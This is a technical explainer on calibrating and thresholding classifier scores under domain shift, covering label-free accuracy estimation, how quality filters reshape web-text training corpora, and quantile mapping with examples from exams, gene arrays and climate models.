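The proof uses two imaginary target domains in which every input is identical and gets the same score. A quarter of the inputs are positive in the first domain and three quarters in the second. A method that can't see the labels receives the same data from both domains, so it must return the same probability q for both. Its errors are |q − ¼| and |q − ¾|. These add up to at least ½, so at least one is ¼ or more. The best choice is q = ½, which is wrong by ¼ in both domains.

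Looking at the inputs as well as the scores doesn't help, because the inputs are the same too. Collecting more unlabelled data doesn't help either, because the proof already assumes the method has the whole distribution.

A second example in the same paper has a less artificial distribution. Half of the inputs score ¼ and half score ¾, and in the source those scores are the true probabilities. One target domain is the same as the source, so its calibration error is 0. In another, the probabilities are swapped. Three quarters of the low-scoring inputs are positive and only a quarter of the high-scoring ones are, so every prediction is wrong by ½. The score distribution and the prevalence of 50% are the same in all three domains, so even an operator who knew the target's prevalence couldn't tell the two targets apart.

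The proofs show that unlabelled data can support a guarantee only when combined with an assumption that excludes one of the two domains. The covariate shift assumption excludes one if the target inputs also occur in the source, because the labelled source data then give the share of positives for each kind of input. A weaker assumption gives a weaker guarantee. For example, if the operator knows only that between 20% and 40% of the inputs with a certain score are positive, a prediction of 30% is wrong by at most 10 percentage points.

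The paper also tested whether score distances predict calibration failures in practice. Eight language models estimated the probability that answers to questions from the eight tasks were correct. The researchers fitted a correction to these probabilities on one task and applied it to another, for a total of 448 transfers. The Wasserstein distance between the two tasks' scores did not predict the error after the transfer. Its estimated effect was slightly negative, and zero was well inside the confidence interval.

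The difference between the tasks in prevalence, meaning the share of answers that were correct, was a weak predictor of how much the correction helped or harmed. The correlation was 0.25 (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.55), and it fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. The only predictor that worked for both sets of answers was the error of the original probabilities on 16 labelled answers from the target task, which was more informative than the full set of unlabelled scores.

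Labels also allow a simple test for some failures, comparing the prevalence with the mean predicted probability. The average calibration error is at least as large as the gap between them. In B, A's calibration curve predicts 26% positives on average but the true figure is 10%, so the probabilities are wrong by at least 16 points on average. In D, the curve correctly predicts 10%, so the test detects no error. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove good calibration. In simulations with 1,024 labelled target inputs, a version of the test with a 95% confidence guarantee detected only 13% of serious failures.

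### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods nevertheless estimate accuracy, the share of inputs a classifier labels correctly, in an unlabelled target domain. Each adds an assumption about how the classifier's outputs relate to its mistakes.

The simplest method estimates accuracy from the classifier's average confidence. Confidence is the probability that the classifier gives to the label it chooses, so an input with a 20% chance of being positive gets a negative label with 80% confidence. Average confidence equals accuracy if the probabilities are calibrated in the target domain, but a domain shift tends to break that calibration.

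Difference of confidences (DoC) estimates target accuracy by lowering the known source accuracy according to how far average confidence has fallen. The simplest version subtracts the fall directly. A more elaborate one creates many artificial samples from labelled source data and fits a regression that predicts the change in accuracy from the change in confidence. This corrects for a classifier that is always overconfident by the same amount, but it assumes that confidence and accuracy fall together in the target as they did in the artificial samples.

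Average thresholded confidence (ATC) counts high-confidence inputs instead of averaging confidence. If the classifier is right on 93% of labelled source inputs, ATC finds the confidence level that 93% of those inputs exceed. It then estimates target accuracy as the share of target inputs above that level. ATC doesn't need calibrated probabilities, but it assumes that the number of low-confidence inputs still matches the number of mistakes on the target domain.

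Model agreement uses two or more networks, usually with the same architecture but trained separately, and estimates the error rate as the share of target inputs on which they disagree. This works if the networks tend to make different mistakes. If they have learned the same shortcut, they can agree on wrong answers.

The invented domains show how much these assumptions matter. Suppose the classifier labels an input positive if A's calibration curve gives it at least a 50% chance of being positive. The curve reaches 50% at a score of 2.10. In A, 93% of inputs have a confidence above 0.70, so ATC uses 0.70 as its threshold. Because the probabilities are calibrated in A, the simple version of DoC gives the same estimates as average confidence.

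| Domain | True accuracy | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| A without scores below 0 | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| B | 86% | 85% | 81% |
| C | 77% | 88% | 84% |
| D | 85% | 93% | 93% |

Average confidence gives the exact accuracy for the filtered version of A, where the calibration curve still holds. It is nearly right in B only because two errors almost cancel. The classifier is too confident about the inputs it labels positive and not confident enough about the rest. In C, both methods miss much of the accuracy loss. In D, they detect no change, and no method that uses only the scores could detect one.

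Accuracy is also a poor guide when positives are rare. Labelling every input in D negative would give 90% accuracy, more than the classifier's 85% in the table. An accuracy estimate that is off by 5 points can make the two look equally good.

### How large the errors are in practice

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compared these methods on image classifiers. They trained networks on ten image collections and estimated the networks' accuracy on altered or newly collected images, in 18 groups of tests. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, tested some of the same methods on two-class classifiers. To imitate covariate shift, Moreo trained classifiers on one of three review collections (two of films, one of businesses) and mixed in reviews from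 another. To imitate label shift, Moreo varied the class prevalence in ten smaller datasets.

The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points. The first row simply assumes that accuracy hasn't changed.

| Method | Images | Reviews (covariate shift) | Smaller datasets (label shift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | | 5.0 | 11 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 | | |
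| DoC | 12.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| ATC | 8.5 | 3.8 | 8 |
| Model agreement | 14.9 | | |

On the reviews, the estimators improved on assuming no change by only about 1.3 points. They helped more under label shift, where accuracy changed more. DoC had an advantage there because Moreo fitted its regression to samples with many different prevalences, the same kind of shift as in the test. An operator would have to guess which kind of shift to prepare for.

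The errors vary widely between datasets, which can't be seen from the averages. On handwritten digits, average confidence was wrong by 2 points, ATC by 10 and model agreement by 25. On new versions of the ImageNet photographs, ATC was wrong by 2.5 points and average confidence by 5.8. On corrupted images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, all of these methods were wrong by 17 points or more.

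Li and colleagues argue that such methods fail because they rely on the outputs of the same classifier whose accuracy they are trying to estimate. Their method also uses CLIP, a general model trained on images and their captions. It rescales CLIP's probabilities to match the classifier's level of confidence, averages the two models' predictions with more weight on the more confident one, and measures how well the classifier agrees with the result. It then converts this agreement into an estimate of accuracy using a threshold chosen on labelled source data, as in ATC.

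The average error fell to 6.5 points, although the method was the best in only six of the 18 groups. Using CLIP alone, with its predictions treated as the true labels, gave an error of 10.3 points. But when Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, the error was 8.1 points, still slightly below that of ATC. Much of the improvement over average confidence therefore seems to come from the threshold, and CLIP's predictions account for perhaps 1.6 points. Using an outside model also assumes that it doesn't share the classifier's mistakes in the new domain.

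### One problem in three forms

Estimating accuracy, estimating prevalence and calibrating scores have largely separate literatures. Moreo proves that for a classifier with two classes, a perfect method for any one of these tasks would also solve the other two.

Suppose an operator can perfectly calibrate scores on any set of unlabelled inputs. The average calibrated probability is then the prevalence. To find the accuracy, the operator splits the inputs by the label the classifier gives them and calibrates each group separately. The average probability in the positive group is the share of positive labels that are correct, and one minus the average in the negative group is the share of negative labels that are correct.

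A perfect method for estimating prevalence would also give the calibration curve. The operator would use it to estimate what share of the inputs with a given score is positive, then repeat this for every score.

Perfect accuracy estimates give the prevalence through

prevalence = share labelled positive × accuracy among them + share labelled negative × (1 − accuracy among them).

In domain A, with the cutoff of 2.10, the classifier labels 6.2% of inputs positive and is correct for 74% of them. It labels the other 93.8% negative and is correct for 94.2% of those. The formula gives 0.062 × 0.74 + 0.938 × 0.058 ≈ 0.10, which is A's prevalence.

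These results extend the impossibility proof to all three tasks. A method that could always find the accuracy or the prevalence without labels or assumptions could also be used to calibrate the scores, which the proof rules out. For example, in the same pair of domains, a classifier that labels every input positive is right a quarter of the time in one and three quarters of the time in the other, and we cannot tell which is which from the unlabelled data.

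The equivalence holds only for methods that are right about every group of inputs, including the inputs that share any given score. Real methods can be right about the full set of inputs but wrong about groups within it. In B, average confidence was within a percentage point of the true accuracy, but the probabilities used to compute it were badly wrong. At a score of 1.645, the estimated chance of a positive was 29%, when the true chance was 5%.

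Moreo also adapted existing methods from each task to the other two, with mixed results. TransCal, a calibration method designed for covariate shift, estimated prevalence on the mixed reviews better than any other method, including those designed for the purpose, but it came last under label shift. KDEy, a mixture model like the one Wu and Resnick examined, came first under label shift but did worse on the reviews than simply counting the inputs the classifier labelled positive.

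Moreo concludes that choosing a method requires knowing the type of shift, and calls for more research on how to detect it. But as Tasche warned, an operator can't in general identify the type of shift from unlabelled data alone. The operator has to either use what they know about how the domains differ, for example that an outbreak has made a disease more common, or label some inputs from the target domain.

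## Which domains fill the top of the ranking

An operator who applies one threshold to several domains can see which domains the inputs above it come from without labelling any of them. These inputs are called the tail, and the share from each domain is the tail composition. If one domain supplies far more of the tail than its size would suggest, that domain is a good place to start labelling.

Write w_d for domain d's share of all inputs, and r_d(t) for the share of d's inputs that score at or above a threshold t. Then

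d's share of the tail = w_d · r_d(t) / Σₖ wₖ · rₖ(t),

where the sum runs over all the domains. Dividing this share by w_d gives the domain's enrichment. A domain with an enrichment of 1 is as common in the tail as in the whole pool.

Suppose we pool A and B in equal parts. At the threshold of 1.645, 10.9% of A's inputs pass and 32.5% of B's do, so B's share of the tail is

0.5 × 0.325 / (0.5 × 0.109 + 0.5 × 0.325) ≈ 75%,

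and its enrichment is 1.5, although B holds exactly half of the positives. At a threshold of 4, only 0.23% of A's inputs and 1.71% of B's pass, and B's share rises to 88%.

The same 1-point offset raises B's pass rate more at the stricter threshold. B's inputs pass 3 times as often as A's at 1.645 and 7.4 times as often at 4. The ratio grows because a normal curve falls off proportionally faster further out. If the scores fell off exponentially, the offset would multiply B's rate by the same factor at every high threshold.

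The stricter threshold mainly hurts recall, catching 16% of B's positives and only 2% of A's. Checking precision would hardly reveal the problem, since 99% of A's inputs that score 4 or more are positive, as are 93% of B's.

Enrichment also depends on the domain's share of the pool. A domain that makes up half the pool can't have an enrichment above 2, even if it fills the whole tail. At a threshold of 4, B's enrichment is 1.8 if it supplies half the pool and 7.0 if it supplies 1%. The ratio of the two domains' rates is 7.4 in both cases, so that ratio is better for comparing pools with different mixes.

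### Reading the composition across thresholds

A composition curve plots each domain's share of the tail against the threshold. At a very low threshold everything passes, so each domain's share equals its share of the pool. The table gives the curves for B, C and D, each pooled in equal parts with A.

| Threshold | Share of A and B that passes | B's share of the tail | C's share of the tail | D's share of the tail |
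|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 61% | 56% | 50% |
| 1 | 39% | 71% | 66% | 50% |
| 1.645 | 22% | 75% | 72% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 76% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 4% | 80% | 79% | 50% |
| 4 | 1% | 88% | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 94% | 80% | 50% |

C's curve levels off at 80% because almost everything that scores above 3 in A and C is positive, and C holds 80% of the two domains' positives. B's curve keeps climbing towards 100%, but between thresholds of 1.645 and 3 it stays within 3 points of C's, so an operator who looked only at those thresholds couldn't tell an offset from a higher prevalence.

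An offset can make the curve keep climbing, but so could a domain whose positives really were stronger examples than A's, or one whose scores were more spread out. The curve can also be flat when the classifier fails on a domain. D supplies exactly half of the tail at every threshold, even though its scores are unrelated to its labels.

### Small counts in the tail

The most informative part of the curve also has the fewest inputs. With 1,000 inputs each from A and B, an operator would expect about 2 from A and 17 from B to score 4 or more. B's observed share would be 17/19, or 89%. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives 76% to 103%, and the upper limit is impossible. An exact binomial interval gives 67% to 99%.

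Dividing this by B's share of the pool, which is one half, gives an enrichment between 1.3 and 2.0. The ratio of pass rates shows the uncertainty more clearly, since B's inputs could be passing anywhere from 2 to 76 times as often as A's.

A count of zero also needs a confidence interval. If none of the n inputs in the tail comes from a domain, the upper 95% limit on that domain's share is roughly 3/n. With 30 inputs, the share could still be as high as about 10%.

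These intervals assume that the inputs are independent, but web pages often arrive in batches from one site. If ten of B's 17 pages used the same template, those ten would provide little more information than one page. An operator can allow for this by resampling whole websites instead of single pages and recalculating the composition each time. An operator who checks many domains can also expect some intervals to miss the true value by chance, about one out of 24 at the 95% level.

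### Quality filters for web text

Developers of language models select very strictly from very mixed pools of text. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe using the FineWeb-Edu classifier to cut 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text to 1.3 trillion. They tried several thresholds on its scale from 0 to 5 and chose 3, which gave the best balance between performance on tests of knowledge and on other tests. They had already considered which pages would rank highest when they collected the training labels. They told the language model that rated the pages to focus on school-level knowledge, so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as abstracts of scientific papers.

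A filter like this also changes the mix of subjects. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured this change with WebOrganizer, which sorts web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. They applied two filters, the FineWeb-Edu classifier and DCLM-fastText, to 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. DCLM-fastText gives high scores to text that resembles a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations. Each filter kept the top 30 billion tokens, or 15%, so no topic or format could have an enrichment above 6.7.

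| Topic or format | Share of the corpus | Enrichment, FineWeb-Edu | Enrichment, DCLM-fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Health | 6.5% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Games | 3.0% | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

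Sampling error hardly matters in a corpus of this size, but errors in the topic and format labels do. WebOrganizer's two classifiers learned from labels produced by a much larger language model. Where that model was confident, their labels matched its topic labels 93.5% of the time and its format labels 91.8% of the time. Errors at that rate could badly distort the figures for a rare format such as lists of frequently asked questions, which make up 0.4% of the corpus.

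Wettig and colleagues call quality filters "implicit domain mixers" and tested how much of each filter's benefit came from the mixing. They kept each filter's proportions of every combination of topic and format, but drew documents at random within each combination. They then trained billion-parameter models on these documents and compared their average accuracy on nine tests.

The average was 51.6% with unfiltered text. The FineWeb-Edu filter raised it to 54.2%, and random documents in the same mix of page types reached 53.8%, which is 84% of the gain. DCLM-fastText raised the average to 55.1%, but random documents in its mix reached only 52.8%, or 35% of the gain. Most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit therefore seems to come from selecting the right types of page, while most of DCLM-fastText's seems to come from selecting the right pages within each type. These shares are rough because the gains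 are small. If the 53.8% were half a point lower, FineWeb-Edu's share would be 65%.

A different mixture of topics and formats worked better than FineWeb-Edu's. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, models trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection scored 56.0%, below the 57.5% for unfiltered text. Wettig and colleagues then chose the proportions to suit HellaSwag and MMLU, a test of exam questions, and used the filter only to pick documents within each topic and format. The HellaSwag score rose to 62.5%, and the average over all nine tests rose from 54.2% to 56.2%.

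The best proportions depended heavily on the test. The mixture recommended for MMLU alone had 6.4 times as much science and technology as the corpus, while the one for HellaSwag alone had half as much. So whether a higher share of science pages is an error depends partly on what the developer wants the model to do.

The two classifiers also disagree about individual pages. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compared them on one Common Crawl snapshot and found 11.4 million documents that at least one classifier rated as high quality. Both classifiers gave that rating to only 10% of these documents. Of the documents that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly, the DCLM classifier also rated 22% highly. In a larger set of snapshots, the DCLM classifier rated 11% of all text highly, so the overlap was only about twice what random selection would give.

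The comparison also ranked web domains (site names such as britannica.com) by how many highly rated pages each supplied. Only 368 domains were in the top 1,000 for both classifiers. Dictionaries and encyclopedias ranked high for FineWeb-Edu, while LiveJournal, IMDb and a fan fiction site ranked high for DCLM, which fits DCLM's enrichment of creative writing. WordPress came first on both lists, but that may only reflect how many pages it hosts. The lists count the pages selected from each site but not the pages crawled, so they can't be used to calculate enrichment.

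Although the two selections overlap little, models trained on them did about equally well, with average accuracies of 59.0% for FineWeb-Edu and 58.4% for DCLM. A page's absence from one classifier's top-ranked pages is therefore weak evidence that the page is poor. To grade their own dataset, Su and colleagues combined the DCLM classifier with two new ones and gave the top grade to any document that at least one of the three placed in its top 5%. They also kept documents with lower grades. In their tests, combining the three classifiers raised the share of text rated highly to 25%, from between 9% and 14% for each one alone, and the average accuracy was 59.4%.

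### Why the tail need not resemble the reference set

Nait Saada and colleagues found that making a filter stricter often doesn't make the documents it keeps more like those the classifier learned to treat as good. They trained small language models on increasingly strict selections, using several reference sets. Accuracy on a test of school science questions generally rose as the selection got stricter. But for most of the reference sets, the models got better at predicting the reference text only up to a point, then got worse. With two of the sets, the strictest selections made the models worse at this than no filtering at all.

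This happens because such a classifier ranks documents by the ratio of their frequency in the reference set to their frequency on the web. Suppose recipes make up 30% of the reference set and 10% of the web, while mathematical proofs make up 2% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. The ratio is 3 for recipes and 20 for proofs. A strict filter keeps the proofs and discards the recipes, even though recipes are fifteen times as common in the reference set.

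Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by splitting one reference set into ten groups by the classifier's score. Stricter filtering consistently improved prediction only for the highest-scoring groups, meaning those least like ordinary web text. These groups were also the closest to the science questions. The researchers conclude that filtering helps more by removing poor text than by matching the reference set.

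Another of their experiments supports this. They used a filter to build a reference set large enough to train on directly, then used that set to filter the web again. A model trained on the reference set scored 50.1%, while one trained on the top 1% from the second filter scored 53.8%. So for an operator reading a composition curve, comparing the tail with the reference set is a poor check, because a domain can be much more common in the tail than in either the web or the reference set and the selection may still be useful.

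### Whose text earlier filters removed

Researchers had noticed the effect on composition some years earlier. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) used a classifier much like GPT-3's, trained to distinguish ordinary web pages from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gao set the filter to discard between 41% and 93% of documents and trained a model on the same amount of text at each setting. On most tests with a clear trend, accuracy rose at first and then fell as filtering tightened.

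To find out why, Gao measured how much of the filtered text resembled books. This share stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then fell sharply. If the classifier had been measuring quality in general, the share should have risen as junk pages were removed, because they look nothing like books. The share of text resembling medical abstracts began to fall earlier. Accuracy also fell on a test based on novels and on one based on medical abstracts, in each case after the share of matching text had begun to fall.

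Part of this decline may come from how Gao measured it. The second classifier separated books from Reddit-linked pages, so any filter that made the text more like Reddit-linked pages would tend to make it look less like books. The falls in accuracy are separate evidence that filtering removed something useful, although they don't show that it was the books and abstracts.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) asked whose pages such filters removed. They used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to identify each site's subject, its location and, for individuals, the creator's occupation. They then applied ten filters, including four quality classifiers that differed only in their reference sets.

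The classifier based on Reddit-linked pages, when set to keep the top 10% of all pages, kept 32% of pages from news and media sites, 3.2 times the overall rate, and 43% of game developers' pages. When it removed only the bottom 10%, it removed 31% of home inspectors' pages and 26% of estate agents'. Changing the reference set to Wikipedia changed which subjects ranked highest, and that classifier kept a disproportionately large share of pages about universities, film and music.

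The language filter CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove English-language sites associated with Eastern Asia as those associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language. In other cases, language detectors misidentified English text that contained foreign names.

Lucy and colleagues expected the filters to favour organisations, which can afford editors, but nearly all of them kept individuals' pages more often. They also found that pages from favoured occupations tended to score even higher when they used more of that occupation's vocabulary. For the lowest-scoring occupations, such words didn't help or lowered the score. This suggests the classifiers were responding to the subject. But some low-scoring pages may have deserved their scores. Many pages from online shops consisted of product names and specifications, and had probably relied on pictures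 for the rest.

### Real quality or a score offset

A domain can fill the top of the ranking because more of its inputs are good, or because the classifier scores it too high, for example by relying on a marker that predicted the label only in the training data. FineWeb-Edu's filter raised the share of science pages, which looks at least partly justified, since even random documents drawn in the same domain proportions improved the models.

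Other cases look more like offsets. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to rate text, using GPT-3.5's comparisons of pairs of documents as training data. Some pages it rated highly for educational value were about schools or universities but didn't teach anything. The model also rated English Wikipedia articles above those in other languages, even though GPT-3.5 had been instructed to ignore language. English articles may really be better on average, so the language pattern is weaker evidence of an offset than the high ratings for pages about schools and universities.

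QuRating also describes a sampling method that limits the effect of an offset, even when we don't know whether there is one. It draws documents at random, with probability proportional to exp(s/τ), instead of keeping only those with the top scores. Here s is the score, and a higher temperature τ makes the score count less. When the sample is a small part of the pool, a 1-point offset multiplies a domain's chances by e^(1/τ), however few documents are drawn. With τ = 2, B would supply 62% of a sample from A and B, whereas it supplies 88% of the inputs scoring 4 or more.

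In a test on the AboutMe websites, sampling 10% of pages by educational value with τ = 2 kept 16% of pages about research and universities and 6% of those about women's fashion. Keeping the top 10% instead made such differences far larger. Both selections averaged 46.7% accuracy on ten tests. But sampling reduces a topic's overrepresentation just as much whether or not it is deserved.

An operator can tell the two apart by comparing labels at equal scores, as with the cross-domain gaps earlier. The operator chooses a narrow band of scores, draws the same number of inputs from each domain within it, and has people label them all by the same standard. Labelling a random sample of each domain's tail isn't quite enough, because precision also depends on how far above the threshold each domain's inputs lie. The labellers should see the inputs in mixed order, without the scores and, where possible,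 without knowing the domain.

If the scores mean the same thing in both domains, the share of positives in the band will be about the same. The table shows the result the test would give for each invented domain when pooled equally with A. In A, 29% of inputs scoring 1.645 and 1.5% of those scoring 0 are positive.

| Domain | Share of the tail at 1.645 | Positive at a score of 1.645 | Positive at a score of 0 |
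|---|---|---|---|
| B | 75% | 5% | 0.2% |
| C | 72% | 71% | 8% |
| D | 50% | 10% | 10% |

B and C fill almost the same share of the tail, but the test shows that B's scores are too high and C's are too low. C already supplies 72% of the tail, and would supply 82% if the operator raised its scores until equal scores meant equal probabilities. Cutting C to half of the tail for balance would replace inputs from C with less promising ones from A.

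D shows why one band isn't enough. At 1.645, D and B both have fewer positives than A, but at 0, D has more than A. A constant offset could not produce both of D's results.

The choice of band affects how many labels the test needs. A and B differ most at a score of about 2.6, where 73% of A's inputs are positive and 27% of B's. About 20 labels from each domain would be enough to detect that difference with 80% power, compared with about 45 from each at 1.645 and about 95 at 4, where most inputs in both domains are positive. The band must also be narrow. Between scores of 1 and 3, the share of positives in A rises from 10% to 86%, so two domains with identical calibration curves could have very different shares of positives in a band that wide. Pairing inputs from the two domains that have nearly the same score avoids this problem.

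For web text, the developer first has to decide what counts as a positive. Labellers could take pages from science sites and hobby sites that FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored close to 3, and judge them by the instructions used to create its training labels. This would show whether the classifier overrates one kind of page by that standard, but not whether the standard suits the model being trained. For example, a guide to fixing a tap might fail as a school lesson but still help the model on a test of common sense.

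## Quantile mapping of all scores

Quantile mapping makes scores from a new domain follow the source domain's distribution, without needing labels from the new domain. It replaces each target score with the source score that has the same percentile rank. For example, an input at the 89th percentile of domain B gets the score at the 89th percentile of domain A, which is 1.645. The operator then applies A's threshold as before.

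The method corrects domain B perfectly. In domain C, where the old threshold gives the same FPR and recall as in A, it makes the classifier miss more than half of the positives it had been catching.

### The map and how to compute it

With F as the CDF of the source scores and G as the CDF of the target scores, the map is

T(s) = F⁻¹(G(s)).

G turns a target score s into a percentile, and F⁻¹ turns that percentile into a source score. If both distributions are continuous, the mapped scores follow the source distribution exactly. This is because the percentiles G(s) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the share of mapped scores at or below any value x equals the share of percentiles at or below F(x), which is F(x).

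In practice the operator has two samples instead of two known distributions, and computes the map as follows:

1. Sort the source scores and the target scores.
2. Give each target score a rank, equal to the share of the target sample below it plus half the share equal to it.
3. Rank the source scores in the same way. Without ties, the i-th of n sorted scores has rank (i − ½)/n.
4. For each target score, find the source scores ranked just above and just below it, and interpolate between them.

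Suppose the source sample is 0, 1, 2, 3, 6 and the target sample is 2, 4, 4, 5, 9. The target scores have ranks 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 and become 0, 1.5, 1.5, 3 and 6. A new target score of 4.5 is halfway between 4 and 5, so it becomes 2.25.

A new score of 12 is above every score in the target sample, so it has no rank there. The operator can map it to the highest source score, 6, but then all such extreme inputs tie. Extending the last correction, which lowered 9 by 3 points, turns 12 into 9 instead. This keeps extreme inputs in order, but no data support the exact value.

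Ties among the source scores do more harm than ties among the target scores. If 30% of the source inputs score exactly 0, the lowest 30% of the target inputs all become 0 and lose their order. The map is then no longer strictly increasing, so it can change the AUC. Classifiers that round their outputs or give most inputs the minimum score have this problem.

The map is also least certain at the top, where there are few scores. With 100 scores from B, the standard error of the new threshold is about 0.24, even if the operator knows A's distribution exactly. An error of that size in either direction would put B's FPR at 3% or 8% instead of 5%. With 10,000 scores the standard error is 0.024.

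An operator who uses only one threshold t doesn't need the whole map, because

T(s) ≥ t exactly when s ≥ G⁻¹(F(t)).

A system with one threshold only needs to move it to the target-domain score with the same percentile. Developers of multilingual text datasets do this when they keep the top 10% of pages in each language. The full map is useful when a system has several thresholds, or when inputs from several domains share one ranked queue.

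A simpler correction matches only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the two sets of scores:

T(s) = μ_source + (σ_source/σ_target)(s − μ_target).

This is quantile mapping restricted to a straight line, and the two give the same result if the distributions have the same shape. *Super-delta*, a paper on gene-expression analysis, describes a version that uses the median and the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles), so that a few extreme values have less influence. Both versions estimate only two quantities per domain, so they vary less than the full map in small samples, but they can't correct a shift that stretches one part of the scale more than another.

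### What the map assumes

Quantile mapping is right if inputs at the same percentile in the two domains deserve the same treatment. When the treatment depends on how likely an input is to be positive, this means that

Q(y=1 | G(s) = u) = P(y=1 | F(s) = u) for every percentile u.

Averaging each side over all percentiles gives the prevalence, so the two domains must have the same prevalence. They must also have the same AUC, because positives and negatives must be distributed across the percentiles in the same way in both.

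Sometimes who gets treated depends on capacity instead. If a hospital's nurses can check only one patient in ten, they should check the tenth at highest risk, however sick the patients are overall. A percentile threshold is then correct by definition, provided the classifier ranks the hospital's patients well.

The table shows what happens when the operator maps each invented domain's scores onto A's and keeps the threshold of 1.645. The second column gives the equivalent threshold on the original scores.

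| Domain | Equivalent threshold | FPR before and after | Recall before and after | Precision before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2.645 | 26%, 5% | 91%, 64% | 28%, 59% |
| C | 2.63 | 5%, 0.4% | 64%, 27% | 89%, 98% |
| D | 1.645 | 11%, 11% | 11%, 11% | 10%, 10% |
| A without scores below 0 | 2.13 | 10%, 3% | 65%, 46% | 59%, 75% |

In B, G(s) = F(s − 1), so the map subtracts 1 from every score and restores all three rates. In D, the two score distributions are identical, so the map changes no scores, and the classifier still can't rank D's inputs.

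In C, the map corrects for the larger share of positives as if it were an offset. A's threshold flags 10.9% of A's inputs, so the map flags 10.9% of C's inputs, although 40% of C's inputs are positive. Out of 10,000 inputs from C, the new threshold catches about 1,060 positives, down from about 2,560 with the old one, while false alarms fall from 300 to 26. An input just below the new threshold has a 94% chance of being positive, compared with 29% just below A's threshold. Matching the mean and standard deviation causes nearly the same error, with a threshold of 2.53 and a recall of 30%.

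The old threshold is still right in the filtered version of A, but every remaining input has a lower percentile than before, so the map raises the threshold. Someone who wants to act on a 29% chance of a positive would then act only when the chance reached 52%.

A smaller change in prevalence causes a proportionately smaller loss of recall. If A's prevalence rose from 10% to 15% and nothing else changed, the map would put the threshold at 1.87, and recall would fall from 64% to 55%.

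Real domains can have both an offset and a different prevalence. In a domain with B's offset and C's prevalence, the operator needs a threshold of 2.645 to keep the FPR at 5%. The original threshold of 1.645 gives an FPR of 26%. Quantile mapping raises the threshold to 3.63, about as far above 2.645 as the original was below it. At 3.63, the FPR is 0.4% and recall is 27%.

The map gives C and the stretched domain described earlier the same threshold of 2.63. This threshold restores A's rates in the stretched domain but severely reduces recall in C, and the operator can't detect that failure from the scores alone.

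### Exams, genes and rainfall

Testing organisations use the same map to compare scores from two versions of an exam, and call it equipercentile equating. If 60 points on the spring version and 66 on the autumn version both fall at the 80th percentile, they count as equal. The danger is the same as in C. If the autumn candidates are better prepared, equating takes away marks they earned.

Exam designers collect data in ways that let them separate differences in difficulty from differences in ability. They can hand out two versions of an exam at random in the same sitting, so that the groups differ in ability only by chance and any gap in scores comes from the exams. If the groups must take the exam on different dates, designers can include some of the same questions in both versions and use them to estimate the difference in ability. Similarly, a hospital could scan the same patients on its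 old and new scanners. The prevalence would then be the same in both sets of scans, which would make quantile mapping much safer.

Biologists adopted the method for microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes in a sample. Chips differ in overall brightness for technical reasons, and by 2003 statisticians were correcting for this with increasingly complicated curves. *Making Informed Choices about Microarray Data Analysis* recounts how Benjamin Bolstad, then a student, proposed replacing the curves with a method later called quantile normalisation. It pools the values from all the chips into one standard distribution and maps each chip's values onto it. The method worked as well as most of the complicated ones and became a default in widely used free software.

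Quantile normalisation assumes that all the samples have the same distribution of gene activity. This is reasonable if only a few genes differ between them, but much less so when comparing tumours with healthy tissue, where thousands may differ. Hicks and Irizarry (2015), in *quantro*, warn that researchers who confuse technical variation with biological variation can make false discoveries. Their test helps researchers decide whether to normalise at all. It calculates the ratio of the variation in distributions between groups to the variation within groups, then shuffles the group labels many times to see how large a ratio chance would produce. If the actual ratio is well above that range, normalising all the samples together could erase a real difference.

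An operator with many sites could use the same idea. If the score distributions of ten hospitals in one country differ from each other as much as they differ from those of hospitals abroad, the difference between countries may just be ordinary variation between sites. But the operator can't tell what caused a large difference between groups from its size alone. If a laboratory processed all its tumour samples on one machine and all its healthy samples on another, differences between the machines could cause the whole gap.

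Hicks and Irizarry also mention an older approach that scaled each sample by "house-keeping" genes, whose activity researchers expected to be stable. This resembles matching only the quantiles of known negatives, since both rely on a reference group rather than the whole distribution. *A cross-package Bioconductor workflow for analysing methylation array data*, a guide to a different kind of genetic measurement, says that no single normalisation method is universally considered best.

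Quantile mapping can also alter the long-term trends that climate scientists want to measure. They build a quantile map between a climate model's output for past decades and weather records, then apply it to the model's projections. If the model's daily temperatures vary twice as much as the real ones, the map halves every departure from the model's past average, so a projected warming of 4 degrees becomes 2. This is an improvement only if the model exaggerates long-term warming as well as daily swings, which the map can't establish.

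Cannon, Sobie and Murdock (2015), in *Bias Correction of GCM Precipitation by Quantile Mapping*, found that standard quantile mapping could greatly inflate projected trends in extreme rainfall over Canada. They proposed a variant that preserves the climate model's relative change at each quantile.

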